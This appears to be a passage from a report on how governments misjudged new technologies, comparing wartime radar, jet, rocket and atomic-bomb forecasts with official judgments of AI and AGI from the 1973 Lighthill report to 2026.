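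Accuracy did improve. A 1974 intelligence estimate, which Miller scored as a check, was right 89 per cent of the time. By then analysts could compare new cases with several countries that had built or rejected the bomb, whereas in 1945 they had only the American project to go by.

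## Why the judgments went wrong: advice, secrecy and official scepticism

American analysts forecast better once they had several nuclear programmes to compare. Comparing the judgments made from 1930 to 1961 also makes it easier to test the explanations for them.

| Judgment | Date | Who made it | Error | What corrected it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar can detect aircraft in time to matter | 1935 | British Air Ministry | None | The Daventry test confirmed it |
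| Radar on centimetre waves is not worth pursuing | Until 1943 | German radar specialists | Underestimate | A British bomber wrecked near Rotterdam |
| Radar has little military value | Until 1941 | Japanese officers | Underestimate | Yoji Ito's visit to Germany |
| The jet engine is impractical | 1930–1939 | British Air Ministry | Underestimate | Whittle's engine, two years after it first ran |
| Gas turbines are too heavy for aircraft | June 1940 | US National Academy committee | Underestimate | Whittle's engine, which General Arnold saw in 1941 |
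| The V-2 is worth its cost | 1942–1943 | Hitler and the German army | Overestimate | Nothing before Germany's defeat |
| The V-2 cannot exist, or carries a giant warhead | 1943–1944 | British rocket specialists and Lord Cherwell | Both | Wreckage from Sweden and Poland |
| A uranium bomb is a remote prospect | 1939–1941 | Briggs's committee in Washington | Underestimate | The British findings |
| A bomb plant will cost $20 million | July 1941 | MAUD committee | Overestimate | Experiments and construction from 1942 |
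| No country will win the war with nuclear weapons | Early 1942 | German army | Underestimate of the United States | Hiroshima |
| No country can build a bomb during the war | March 1943 | Japanese navy's committee | Underestimate of the United States | Hiroshima |
| The bomb deserves only a modest effort | 1941–1945 | Soviet leaders | Underestimate | Hiroshima |
| Germany may be close to a bomb | 1941–1944 | Britain and the United States | Overestimate | Papers captured at Strasbourg |
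| The first Soviet bomb will probably come in mid-1953 | 1946–1949 | American intelligence agencies | Underestimate | Radioactive dust from the test |
| The Soviet Union will have 500 long-range missiles by 1962 | 1958–1961 | American intelligence agencies | Overestimate | Satellite photographs |

Nine of the fourteen errors are underestimates and four are overestimates. British experts made both kinds of error about the V-2. The German army and the Japanese navy correctly judged what they could build themselves, and misjudged only what the United States could build.

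### Snow's parable

C. P. Snow's *Science and Government* is still the best-known account of how scientific advice to governments goes wrong. In the lectures behind the book (*Godkin Lecture Series at Harvard University; Lecture #1*), Snow (1960) argued that in advanced societies a handful of men make the most important choices in secret, without understanding what the choices rest on. He thought this was as true of Britain and the United States as of the Soviet Union, and his examples included the decisions to build and use the atomic bomb. He made the case through what he called a parable about two men, Tizard and Lindemann (later Lord Cherwell), and two choices, one about radar and the other about the bombing of German cities.

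The historian Lisa Jardine recounts the bombing dispute in The Tanner Lectures on Human Values. In 1942 Cherwell calculated that, if Britain concentrated on building and using bombers, it could destroy half the houses in Germany's larger towns within eighteen months. Tizard checked the statistics and thought the estimate five times too high. By Snow's account, everyone agreed that the offensive was not worth concentrating on if Tizard was right. Churchill trusted Cherwell. According to Snow, the postwar survey of bomb damage showed that Cherwell's figure was ten times too high. Blackett, who had also objected, later confessed to "a haunting sense of personal failure" for not arguing more persuasively.

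Snow concluded that the only scientist among non-scientists is dangerous, "whoever he is", and that Britain should never again tolerate a "scientific overlord". He wanted advisory committees to have enough members who could follow a scientific argument, and schools to teach everyone science alongside art and literature.

Watson-Watt called Snow's story "nonsense" and said that Lindemann had supported radar all along, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Radar Inventor Blasts Snow's Godkin Thesis On Tizard, Lindemann*. But Campbell, in *Doing ‘All We Can To Help Mr Tizard’*, cites her father Sholto Douglas, an air force officer who organised radar trials, as writing that Lindemann never really believed in radar. The International Churchill Society takes a middle view, that Lindemann wanted his own ideas to come first. Snow worked mainly from Tizard's papers, so he had one side's record of the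 quarrel. Even a friendly report of his second lecture, The Harvard Crimson's *Snow Continues Parable of Government Policy* (1960), remarked that the scenes and characters seemed to come from a novel.

The objection about dates is stronger. Langworth points out in *Frederick Lindemann* that the War Cabinet approved the bombing of cities in February 1942, before Cherwell sent his paper on 30 March. On this account, the scientists were disputing Cherwell's statistics, while ministers still had to decide how to allocate new bombers. Cherwell's paper strengthened the case for a policy that he had not decided alone.

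Snow replied in an appendix that his critics had missed the point. *Snow's Appendix Answers Critics*, in The Harvard Crimson, reported his view that the danger lay in Lindemann's isolated power, whatever his mistakes. Lindemann's record supports this narrower claim. He gave Churchill sound advice on the atomic bomb in 1941 and bad advice on the rocket in 1943, and his bombing figures were badly wrong. The rocket mistake did little harm because R. V. Jones contradicted him in front of the ministers. Tizard could not do the same over the bombing because he had lost his influence by 1942. A second opinion would not have taken much time. In 1941 the panel reviewing the MAUD report needed only about a month more than Churchill gave it.

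### Where advice was blocked, and where it was wrong

Snow was describing bad advice that nobody could challenge. The more common complaint is that good advice never reaches decision-makers, which explains four of the errors in the table well. Briggs left the British findings in his safe, and Beria kept them from Soviet physicists. Solid-fuel specialists in Britain resisted what Lubbock knew about liquid-fuelled rockets, and Japanese officers took little interest in their own scientists' magnetrons. The complaint partly explains two more errors. Peierls had good evidence that Germany had no crash programme, and many university physicists expected a Soviet bomb sooner than the CIA did.

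The other eight errors do not fit this explanation. Whittle put his engine before the right ministry in 1930. The American turbine committee and the MAUD committee delivered their reports to people who could act on them, and the mistakes were in the reports. Von Braun showed Hitler his film in person. The German radar specialists and the Japanese navy's physicists were themselves mistaken. Nobody in Germany had a sound case for a bomb, so officials had none to suppress. Eisenhower heard the doubts about Soviet missiles and shared them.

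When advice was blocked, a persistent individual often got it through. Ord lists sixteen people whose actions shaped the history of the bomb, and thinks some of them may have moved the date of a working weapon by a year or more. After the war Szilard said that if Congress knew the true history it would create a medal for "meddling foreigners", with Oliphant the first to receive it. But Ord warns that his list favours people whose actions were easy to observe and turned out to matter. Viktor Maslov and Vladimir Shpinel proposed a Soviet bomb in 1940 without success. In 1944 Niels Bohr persuaded Roosevelt that the Allies should tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, but Churchill dismissed the idea.

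Persistent people can also promote bad ideas. In a letter in the Churchill Archives Centre's *Lindemann clashes with the Air Defence Research Committee*, Tizard protests that Churchill, after hearing Lindemann's private criticisms, attacked the committee in writing without asking for Tizard's side. Much like Oliphant, Lindemann had gone round a committee to reach someone with more influence. Oliphant was right about the bomb, but Lindemann was mostly wrong about aerial mines, so a minister approached in this way still has to find someone to check the claim.

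Sometimes scientists gave no advice because nobody had asked for it. Popp and colleagues note that Heisenberg was assigned to devise a source of heat, so they are not surprised that he never worked out a critical mass. In August 1941 Fritz Houtermans, a physicist outside the Uranium Club, outlined a reactor for making plutonium, but the Club did nothing with it. By Ord's account, a German experiment in April 1942 gave the first clear evidence that a self-sustaining reactor was within reach, three months before the Americans had such evidence. Heisenberg realised after the war that he and his colleagues could have used this result to ask for a far larger programme. They didn't, and officials had no reason to reopen the question themselves.

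Nobody had asked Frisch and Peierls for a memorandum either, but Oliphant knew to send it to Tizard, who set up a committee that spent fifteen months checking it. Even a badly chosen question can be useful if the adviser is free to answer a different one. When Wimperis asked about death rays, Watson-Watt suggested using radio to detect aircraft instead.

### What secrecy hid

Secrecy about the American project worked well against Germany and Japan. Two contractors alone interviewed more than 660,000 people for jobs at Hanford and Oak Ridge, but Popp and colleagues write that German intelligence apparently knew nothing of the project. The German army and the Japanese navy therefore had no reason to doubt their forecasts. Soviet secrecy likewise gave the CIA's analysts no reason to doubt theirs in the late 1940s. British secrecy about the magnetron left German specialists with a mistaken view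 of centimetre waves for three years.

Secrecy also stopped scientists from correcting each other. Researchers in both Britain and Germany mismeasured the properties of graphite and dismissed it as a material for reactors. The Americans told the British about the error. Szilard had persuaded Fermi not to publish the right result, so the Germans did not learn it from him and depended on heavy water from a plant in Norway that the Allies repeatedly attacked. The case is not a clear success for secrecy, because scientists also missed published results when they did not know what to look for. Ord adds that Soviet physicists published an accurate result in a leading American journal in 1940, and that the Germans seem not to have noticed it. Soviet physicists in turn took three years to find a 1940 American paper on neptunium, the element from which plutonium forms, and they looked for it only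 after spies had told them about plutonium.

Germany's open publication of physics research did not help the Allies judge its nuclear progress. German journals printed some 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war, many of them by the Uranium Club's leading members. Soviet scientists concluded from a book of Heisenberg's on cosmic rays that Germany was not working on a bomb. In March 1944 Oppenheimer told Groves's intelligence officer that a newly published German paper, taken at face value, put Germany very far behind, but he warned that the ignorance in it might be feigned. Popp and colleagues think the Americans probably never went through the German journals systematically.

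Several errors had little to do with secrecy. Japanese researchers had themselves published on aerials and magnetrons, and nobody was hiding the value of radar from Japanese officers. Whittle described his engine in full in his application to the Air Ministry. The MAUD committee underestimated the cost of an industry that did not yet exist anywhere, so nobody had a better figure to conceal.

### One bit of information

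Ord calls the fact that an atomic bomb could be built one of the most important secrets of the war. That single bit of information mattered because governments did not know even roughly how much a bomb would require, or whether to expect it in years or decades. In Ord's all-pay auction, where losing bidders also pay, a government that spends half of what a bomb requires gets half-built factories and no bomb, so governments that fear this outcome spend less.

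The odds Cherwell gave Churchill in 1941 allow a rough estimate of what it was worth to know that a bomb would work. He put them between two to one against and even money, which is a chance of success of between a third and a half. A government that spends only when it expects to get its money back on average would need the bomb to be worth three times its cost at the lower chance and twice its cost at the higher. If it were certain of success, the bomb would only have to be worth more than it cost. Removing Cherwell's doubts would therefore have been like cutting the price by between a half and two-thirds. A demonstration in another country gives a smaller discount, because it does not guarantee that one's own engineers will succeed or finish in time.

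The comparison with an auction is imperfect because the cost of a bomb depended on physics and industry rather than on rivals' bids. An auction also usually has only one winner, whereas the Soviet Union could still build a bomb after the United States did. Rivals mattered mainly because they could make a country's bomb come too late. For Germany or Japan, one finished after the war would have been nearly worthless.

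Knowing that an atomic bomb is feasible makes it easier to build only if a government believes it. Soviet leaders learned this from their spies in 1942 and set up a small laboratory, but they built an industry only after Hiroshima. The bombing was the most convincing proof, and the Americans could not keep it secret. Three days after bombing Nagasaki, they also published the Smyth report, from which other governments could learn a good deal about the scale of the work.

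### When doubt was reasonable

A ministry that turns down every new idea will be right most of the time, because most new ideas fail. The Air Ministry offered a prize for killing a sheep with a death ray, and nobody won it. The Japanese navy built a laboratory to develop a similar weapon and got nothing useful from it. American intelligence agencies were even more willing to fund unlikely ideas. *Mind Blown* (Drummond, 2025) studies two of their programmes. MK-ULTRA, which the CIA set up in 1952, looked for methods of brainwashing. STAR GATE, which the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency paid for between 1972 and 1995, investigated whether clairvoyants could see distant places. The CIA closed STAR GATE after an outside review found that it had never guided an intelligence operation. More scepticism would have saved the agencies two decades of spending on it.

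A refusal is therefore not evidence of prejudice, even when the technology later works. The sceptics may have judged a different device from the one proposed. The American committee of 1940 assessed a ship's turbine, and the British rocket specialists worked out the size of a solid-fuelled rocket. Both groups calculated competently, but nobody was proposing to build the devices they rejected.

It also matters whether a cheap test was available. Dowding asked for a demonstration before he would commit money to radar, and the Daventry test gave him a result two weeks after Watson-Watt's memo. The Air Ministry could have tested Whittle's engine for a few thousand pounds but would not pay, which is much harder to defend. The German army had no cheap way to test a bomb in 1942, and it was right that a bomb would come too late. Groves made a similar choice in late 1943 when he ended American research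 on uranium centrifuges. Small teams got centrifuges to work after the war, and they became the most efficient way to separate uranium. But dropping them was sensible, because other methods were further along and Groves needed a bomb before the war ended.

The Air Ministry treated radar and the jet so differently in 1936 that a general distrust of new technology cannot explain its behaviour. Campbell describes how quickly the ministry could move on radar. On 13 July Tizard asked the deputy chief of the air staff for trials in guiding fighters to bombers. Douglas wrote to the commander concerned the next day, and the trials began on 5 August. Fighters succeeded in 26 of the first 28 runs, when the bombers flew a straight course that the controllers knew. By the following April, bombers were changing height, speed and course, and fighters got within three miles of them in 85 per cent of a set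 of twenty experiments. In October 1936, while these trials were under way, the ministry refused Whittle's company a research grant.

Official scepticism fits the errors over jets and Japan's errors over radar, and it contributed to the slow start in Washington and Moscow. It cannot explain any of the four overestimates. In two of these, the estimates came from people who stood to gain from them. The German army's rocket engineers wanted their rocket, and the US Air Force wanted more missiles.

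### The length of the war

How long a government expected the war to last explains several decisions better than its attitude to science does. A country that expects to win within a year has no use for a weapon that takes three years to build. Popp and colleagues estimate that German atomic bombs could have changed the course of the war only if several had been ready by June 1944, or by the end of that year at the latest. The Manhattan Project took about three years from its formal start in August 1942 to produce its first four bombs. A German project would therefore have had to begin about a year earlier than the American one, when Germany still expected a quick victory. By the time its leaders were planning for a long war, it was too late to build the bombs in time.

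The Soviet government had the opposite problem in the autumn of 1941, when it might have lost the war within months. The MAUD committee avoided the issue by arguing that the bomb was worth having even if the war ended first. But expectations about the war can explain only what states decided about their own programmes in wartime, not the Air Ministry's treatment of Whittle in 1930 or American estimates of Soviet bombs and missiles.

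### The same overrun in two economies

A mistake about cost would also matter more to a country with less industrial capacity. Ord puts the American programme at $1.83 billion, or about 0.75 per cent of a year's national output, which implies an output of roughly $244 billion. Popp and colleagues give figures for 1940 that make the German economy 44 per cent as large, or about $107 billion on the same scale. If both countries had relied on the MAUD estimate and then paid what the Americans paid, the programme would have taken about 1.7 per cent of a year's output in Germany, compared with 0.75 per cent in the United States.

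| | Cost | Share of a year's output, United States | Share of a year's output, Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium plant, as the MAUD committee estimated it | $20 million | 0.008% | 0.02% |
| Uranium plants, as built | At least $870 million | 0.36% | 0.8% |
| Plutonium plant at Hanford | $390 million | 0.16% | 0.36% |
| Whole programme | $1.83 billion | 0.75% | 1.7% |

The estimate is wrong by the same factor of more than forty in both countries, but the programme would have taken about 2.3 times as large a share of Germany's economic output. It cost the Americans nine days of war spending, and would have cost Germany about three weeks' worth if Germany had devoted the same share of its output to the war. Electricity would have been a bigger strain, because Germany generated less than a third as much. Oak Ridge needed close to 1 per cent of the American supply, which would have been about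 3 per cent of Germany's.

These costs were heavy but not impossible. The whole American bomb programme would have cost Germany 2.3 times as much as the V-2 programme, which it did fund. Cost alone therefore does not explain why Germany did not build the bomb.

The comparison understates Germany's disadvantage. American output grew by more than half between 1940 and 1944, while Germany's grew much less, so the gap was wider by the time most of the money had to be spent. A bomb also required first-rate scientists. Scientific work took only 8 per cent of the American budget, but Ord points out that no country could have found many more such scientists during the war at any price. Half the German nuclear physicists whose work other scientists had cited before 1933 had emigrated.

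### Mirror-imaging and luck

Mirror-imaging, the assumption that a rival thinks and works as you do, can apply only to judgments about rivals, and it can make a state overestimate or underestimate them. Asked why he had not dropped the idea of a bomb, Frisch said that it was fairly obvious and that "very probably some German scientists had had the same idea". His assumption that German physicists thought as he did led the Allies to overestimate Germany. Groves assumed that Soviet engineers would have to repeat every American step, and so he underestimated them. The direction of the error depends on how the rival differs. Germany cared less about the bomb than the Allies did, and Stalin was prepared to commit more to it.

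Americans also went wrong by assuming that the Soviet Union was unlike the United States. In the roundtable by Jackson and colleagues, Jackson recalls that the physicist Herbert York believed the Soviet Union was basically a backward country. Nancy Gallagher suggests that wishful thinking mattered too. Groves's staff expected to find a German bomb but hoped to be proved wrong, whereas American leaders wanted to keep believing that the Soviet Union was far behind. This may be why Groves and Bush accepted the Strasbourg papers so readily, and why the defence secretary at first refused to believe the evidence from the radioactive dust.

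Luck is the hardest explanation to test. When news of fission broke in January 1939, Szilard meant to ask Fermi and the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie to keep quiet about the possibility of a chain reaction, but a bad cold delayed him. The delay probably changed little, because Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Oppenheimer all thought of a chain reaction within about a week of one another, and Joliot-Curie's team published despite Szilard's appeal. General Becker's death shortly before the idea of plutonium reached his office may have mattered more.

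Ignorance sometimes helped. Ord thinks the Americans might have abandoned the plutonium bomb if they had known in advance how hard it would be to design. They found out after committing to it, and it became cheaper than the uranium bomb. The MAUD committee's low cost estimate may have helped the uranium bomb in the same way.

### Too few cases, and all of them famous

The table contains fewer independent cases than it seems to. Seven of its fifteen judgments concern the atomic bomb, and Frisch and Peierls's memorandum influenced the British and American decisions and the reports that reached Moscow. Hiroshima corrected three errors at once, and Groves contributed to two of the others. Nearly all the judgments date from one war or its immediate aftermath, so anything unusual about that war affects most of the table.

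Every technology in the table also worked in the end, which is why historians write about it. This makes its doubters look foolish and its early backers look wise. Officials who turned down death rays were right, but nobody has reason to remember their judgment. The table's nine underestimates and four overestimates may therefore reflect which cases become famous as much as how well people judged. Researchers who have counted forecasts systematically find much better results. Almost 80 per cent of the American forecasts that Miller scored were correct, while only one in fifteen of the table's judgments was simply right.

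The cases still show that a blocked report or an unchallenged adviser can cause a serious error, because historians can trace how it happened in the documents, but they don't show how often this happens. Ord similarly argues that chance played such a large part in the atomic bomb projects that they might end differently if they were run again. A fairer sample would include everything that inventors offered a ministry in a given year, whatever became of it, and the Air Ministry's files from the 1930s would be a good place to start.

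## How governments judged AI, 1973–2025

In 1971 Britain's Science Research Council, which funded much of the country's university research, was receiving more and more applications to work on artificial intelligence. It already had specialist reports, but its chairman, the physicist Brian Flowers, also wanted an outsider's view. He asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work in fluid dynamics. Lighthill spent about two months reading and consulting researchers, and the council published his report in 1973.

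### The Lighthill report

The *Lighthill Report* (1973) judged that researchers had done respectable work in automating particular jobs, such as reading printed text, and in building computer models of the brain, but had achieved much less than they had hoped in both. It was harsher about robots and programs that copied human abilities in toy settings, such as stacking blocks on a table. Their builders justified this work as a link between automation and brain research. Lighthill thought it had achieved little, and without that link he doubted that AI was a single field.

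He identified one general cause, the combinatorial explosion. A program that chooses among ten options at each of ten steps faces ten billion possible sequences, and every further step multiplies the number by ten, so a faster computer hardly helps. The programs that worked avoided this problem by using a great deal of human knowledge about one narrow subject, as DENDRAL did to infer the structure of chemicals from laboratory measurements.

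In 1972, computers read printed characters with difficulty, and handwriting seemed "completely out of reach". Speech programs that learned from more and more speakers could recognise only about ten words. Yet respected scientists had written to Lighthill that an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge was possible in the 1980s, and that machines might surpass people by 2000. He doubted both predictions, and neither came true by its date.

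Lighthill's reasoning held for programs that searched through combinations using rules people had written. Later systems learned to read handwriting and translate languages by finding patterns in huge numbers of examples, using computing power that nobody had in 1972. He was judging a different design from the one that eventually worked, as was the American committee that dismissed the aircraft turbine in 1940.

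The report was also less independent than it looked. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, shows that the council gave Lighthill a preliminary steer, and argues that Lighthill was applying a career-long principle that the best research stays close to practical problems. Donald Michie, who led the robot work at Edinburgh, complained for years that Lighthill had been too hasty and had consulted too few experts. Lighthill's three-part map of the field closely resembles one that Michie had drawn for the council in the 1960s. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", objected in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that the map left out people who studied intelligence for its own sake, whether in brains or machines.

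An overview published with the online text describes a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics and the council that lasted almost a decade. Lighthill doesn't deserve all the blame. According to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), the council already worried that British AI was not delivering, and Edinburgh's researchers were quarrelling so badly that the university considered moving one group to a new department. In 1982 Lighthill claimed that the reorganisation after his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish. But that same year Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist who had endorsed the report in 1973, co-wrote a review recommending a significant upgrade of Edinburgh's staff and facilities.

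### Japan's Fifth Generation

By then the British government faced a rival in Japan, whose Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project with the country's computer makers in 1982 to build a "fifth generation" of machines. These were meant to use many processors at once to draw logical conclusions from stored facts, and to work out what a user wanted without detailed programming. The best AI programs of the day were expert systems, which applied hundreds of rules taken from human specialists to a narrow job such as diagnosing infections. The planners expected better hardware to take this approach much further.

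The *New York Times* reported in June 1992 that Japan's government had spent $400 million on the Fifth Generation project and missed many of its goals, and was now offering the software free to anyone who wanted it. According to the story, which Watkins reproduces in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, the computer industry had moved in a different direction, and the project's long-term commitment, usually considered a Japanese strength, had become a liability. Akarinohon's *Fifth Generation Computer* puts the cost at just under ¥57 billion, or about $320 million. The two dollar figures are probably compatible, because the yen roughly doubled against the dollar during the project.

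The project had alarmed the United States. A document from the period, released by the Nautilus Institute (2012), records "almost unanimous agreement" that the country had to keep its technical dominance in computing for national security reasons. American companies formed a research consortium in Texas. In 1983 the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, began the Strategic Computing Initiative. The agency spent about $1 billion extra on it over ten years (Roland and Shiman, *Strategic Computing*, 2002), at least twice what Japan spent.

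DARPA promised the armed services three applications: a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a naval battle management system. The vehicle first followed a road in 1985, at about walking pace. In 1987 Jack Schwartz, the new head of DARPA's computing office, sharply cut AI funding because he thought expert systems would not lead much further. The agency stopped work on the vehicle soon afterwards, and by 1993 the initiative had gradually become a programme for faster computers.

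Both governments therefore overestimated what they could build in ten years, and the Americans also overestimated Japan. The spending still had some benefits. DARPA's AI researchers produced a planning tool that helped the Army move forces to the Gulf in 1990 and 1991, and the *New York Times* credited the Japanese project with training hundreds, perhaps thousands, of engineers. Self-driving cars arrived some thirty years after the Army's vehicle. Fear of Japan also revived British AI. The Alvey programme, which the government approved in 1983, supported the kind of research the council had lost faith in after Lighthill.

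### Plans, chips and a summit, 2017–2024

Governments kept funding AI research after 1993, but few treated AI as a decisive technology again until the late 2010s. By then programs that learned from examples could recognise faces and speech well, but each did only one kind of task. In May 2017 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the world's top-ranked Go player at a match in China. That July, China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The plan was mostly about industry, with a target of 1 trillion yuan for the core AI sector. According to a white paper by the consultancy Sinolytics, the plan listed the theory of AGI as one topic for exploratory research.

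By October 2022, US officials had reached a different judgment, that computing power would decide who led in AI. That month, the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. It cited Chinese weapons programmes, military modernisation and surveillance as its reasons, and did not mention AGI. Language models could already write fluent paragraphs, but hardly anyone outside the field had used one before OpenAI released ChatGPT seven weeks later.

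Nvidia quickly designed a slower chip to fit the rules. The Commerce Department banned that one too a year later, but the Chinese company DeepSeek had already bought some. In January 2025, DeepSeek released a reasoning model, built with about 2,000 of these chips, that came close to OpenAI's best public model. Many American officials had thought China was further behind.

Local officials in the United States grew more worried about AI after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected officials from counties, cities and townships in spring 2022, and 504 in spring 2023. The share who wanted government to regulate AI rose from 56 to 74 per cent, and the share who expected its long-run effects to be negative rose from 35 to 55 per cent. ChatGPT was the largest AI development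 between the surveys and probably caused much of the change, though the surveys cannot rule out other causes. Of these officials, 52 per cent said they did not know enough to make decisions about AI. In Britain, Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) found that 44 per cent of members of Parliament were optimistic about AI, but only 23 per cent thought they understood what it meant for citizens and society.

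The British government moved quickly all the same. In March 2023 it published a policy paper promising a "pro-innovation approach" with no new regulator. In November it held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". That week Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, turned a small government taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, which would test new models. The strongest model then was OpenAI's GPT-4, which passed many professional exams but also invented facts. A week before the summit, Sunak had said that people might in extreme cases lose control of AI, but that nobody needed to lose sleep over it yet. His government was funding tests to find out, as Dowding had done with radar, though no single test could settle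 the matter.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. It defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in every kind of thinking and would surpass "the sharpest human minds at every task". OpenAI had just released its first reasoning model, which beat specialists on a set of hard science questions but could not reliably carry out long tasks. The commission listed this recommendation first, but its report gave little evidence that China was racing to AGI. Congress did not fund the programme.

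### Four capitals in 2025

| Capital | Said that AGI, or something like it, was close | Gave the idea little weight |
|---|---|---|
| Washington | Ben Buchanan, who had been President Biden's AI adviser: quite likely before Trump leaves office | Sriram Krishnan, White House AI adviser: belief in imminent AGI was "a distraction" and had been proved wrong |
| London | Peter Kyle, technology secretary: AI would be getting close by the end of the parliament, due by 2029 | No minister publicly, as far as is known, but the government's AI plan concentrated on economic growth |
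| Brussels | Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission: AI would approach human reasoning in 2026 | Scientists outside the Commission, who asked her to withdraw the claim |
| Beijing | No national leader gave a date, as far as is known | The August "AI+" plan, which set targets for adoption |

Krishnan was reacting to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025 and which disappointed many users. His colleague David Sacks argued the same week that the leading models were bunching together, whereas believers in a rapid take-off had expected one model to improve itself and leave the others behind. This was reasonable evidence against a runaway lead but little evidence about when AGI would come, because several companies could reach it together. Other evidence from that summer pointed the opposite way. In July, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had solved five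 of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal.

Von der Leyen told a budget conference in May that when the EU negotiated its current budget, people had expected AI to approach human reasoning only around 2050. When campaigners asked the Commission for its evidence, it cited, among other things, public statements by the heads of Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI. All three had a strong interest in the answer, as did the rocket engineers who advised Hitler. Interested advisers can still be right, but "approach human reasoning" is too vague to score as a forecast. In December, *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) argued that Europe still needed a plan to prepare for AGI.

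In London the disagreement was mostly about what to do. In February 2025, as BGR reported, 16 lawmakers from both main parties called for rules aimed at superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability. Labour had promised tougher AI laws before the 2024 election, but in office Keir Starmer put growth first. Also in February 2025, the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on crime and national security. The government never dismissed the more dramatic forecasts. In February 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that some experts believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030 (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

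The American government also acted on both views. In November 2025 Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, an effort to apply AI to science at the national laboratories. The order compared the mission's urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. In December Congress told the Pentagon to set up a committee on advanced AI, including AGI.

### What officials believed about dates

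Two articles from this period describe policymakers in nearly opposite terms. According to TIME, those in Washington had mostly dismissed AGI as marketing hype or a vague metaphor. Tech Policy Press' *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* criticizes policymakers around the world for believing AI companies' promises. It relies on a survey of 475 AI researchers, of whom 76 per cent thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. But a researcher could think this and still expect AGI soon by another route.

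TIME seems closer to the truth about legislators. *What Washington Says About AGI* used one AI model to search for every member of Congress's public statements on AI and another to score how seriously they took AGI. Few members had publicly taken AGI seriously, and those who had were not concentrated in either party. The scoring was rough, by the review's own account, and politicians may hold views they would rather not state publicly.

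The best numbers on expected dates come from people who work on national security. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 American practitioners, 87 per cent of them current or former government staff, between April and July 2026. The median guess for when AI would have human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains was 2032, with 63 per cent expecting it by then and 80 per cent by 2035. The median date for superintelligence was 2038, though twenty respondents said it would never happen.

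These practitioners were probably more interested in AI than their colleagues. The researchers recruited them through professional networks, and 111 of the 350 people they invited responded. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, supported the work. Several respondents rejected the idea of AGI. One wrote that it was not a useful construct for policy, and others thought companies bent the definition to attract investment.

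Many respondents also thought their own institutions were behind. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote. They blamed a shortage of technical staff, which left the government relying on AI companies to assess what AI could do, with no good way to check their answers. Respondents were split on whether reliable warning signs would come before AGI, with 39 per cent confident and 39 per cent sceptical.

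### Does Beijing want AGI?

Americans who favoured a crash programme usually argued that China already had one or soon would. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* quotes OpenAI's claim that China was "determined to overtake us by 2030", then presents a debate over whether Chinese leaders, laboratories and investors were really racing.

Those who believe China is pursuing AGI can cite a Politburo meeting in April 2023, chaired by Xi Jinping, which stressed the importance of developing AGI for the first time. However, the Chinese phrase the Politburo used can also mean "general-purpose AI", which would cover something like ChatGPT. Sinolytics reports that Guangdong and Anhui provinces then issued guidelines for developing AGI. In the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, Johnson (2025) argues that AGI is now part of China's modernisation plans,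 citing a June 2025 meeting at the industry ministry and the AI+ plan, which has milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035.

Sceptics cite the same AI+ plan. Sheehan's *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?* describes its aim as spreading AI applications through the whole economy. Its main targets are for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 per cent adoption by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. In Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy*, the Chinese academic Gong Ke says that the document never mentions AGI because the government puts more weight on getting AI into production and daily life. AEI's *China's AI Strategy* reports that some delegates to the national legislature cheered for an AGI moonshot in 2023, but a year later most saw AGI as a distant goal with little bearing on China's economy. The Wire China writes that China "is not presently racing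 towards AGI".

Johnson answers that Beijing treats general intelligence and wide adoption as reinforcing each other, so a plan for one can serve the other. That may be so, but it makes his claim hard to test, since almost any policy to promote AI would then count as evidence for it. The absence of the word "AGI" from a public plan doesn't prove much either. The American government kept the Manhattan Project secret, and mentioning AGI would have invited tighter chip controls.

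Spending is harder to hide than intentions. In February 2025 Alibaba, one of China's largest AI investors, promised to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on computing over three years. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta together spent well over $300 billion in 2025 alone, much of it on AI data centres. Xi has praised the national mobilisation that built China's first nuclear weapons and satellite, but by the end of 2025 there was no public sign that he had ordered anything similar for AGI.

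On this evidence, the Chinese leadership mainly wanted AI to be widely applied in 2025, and AGI was mostly a goal of particular companies, such as DeepSeek, and a few local governments. The gap in spending is weaker evidence than it looks, because American export controls limited what Chinese companies could buy. A government that wanted AGI but could not get the chips would also have put its effort into applications and domestic chip-making. Arcesati finds roughly this pattern in Beijing's plans for the rest of the decade in *China's next five-year bet on AI*.

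## How governments judge advanced AI in 2026

Donald Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI oversight when he returned to the White House in January 2025, but he did not sign a full order of his own until 2 June 2026. By then Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was withholding its strongest model, Mythos, from the public. According to Fortune (2026), it shared Mythos only with a small group of trusted partners such as big technology companies and banks, though it announced on 2 June that it had added another 150 organisations.

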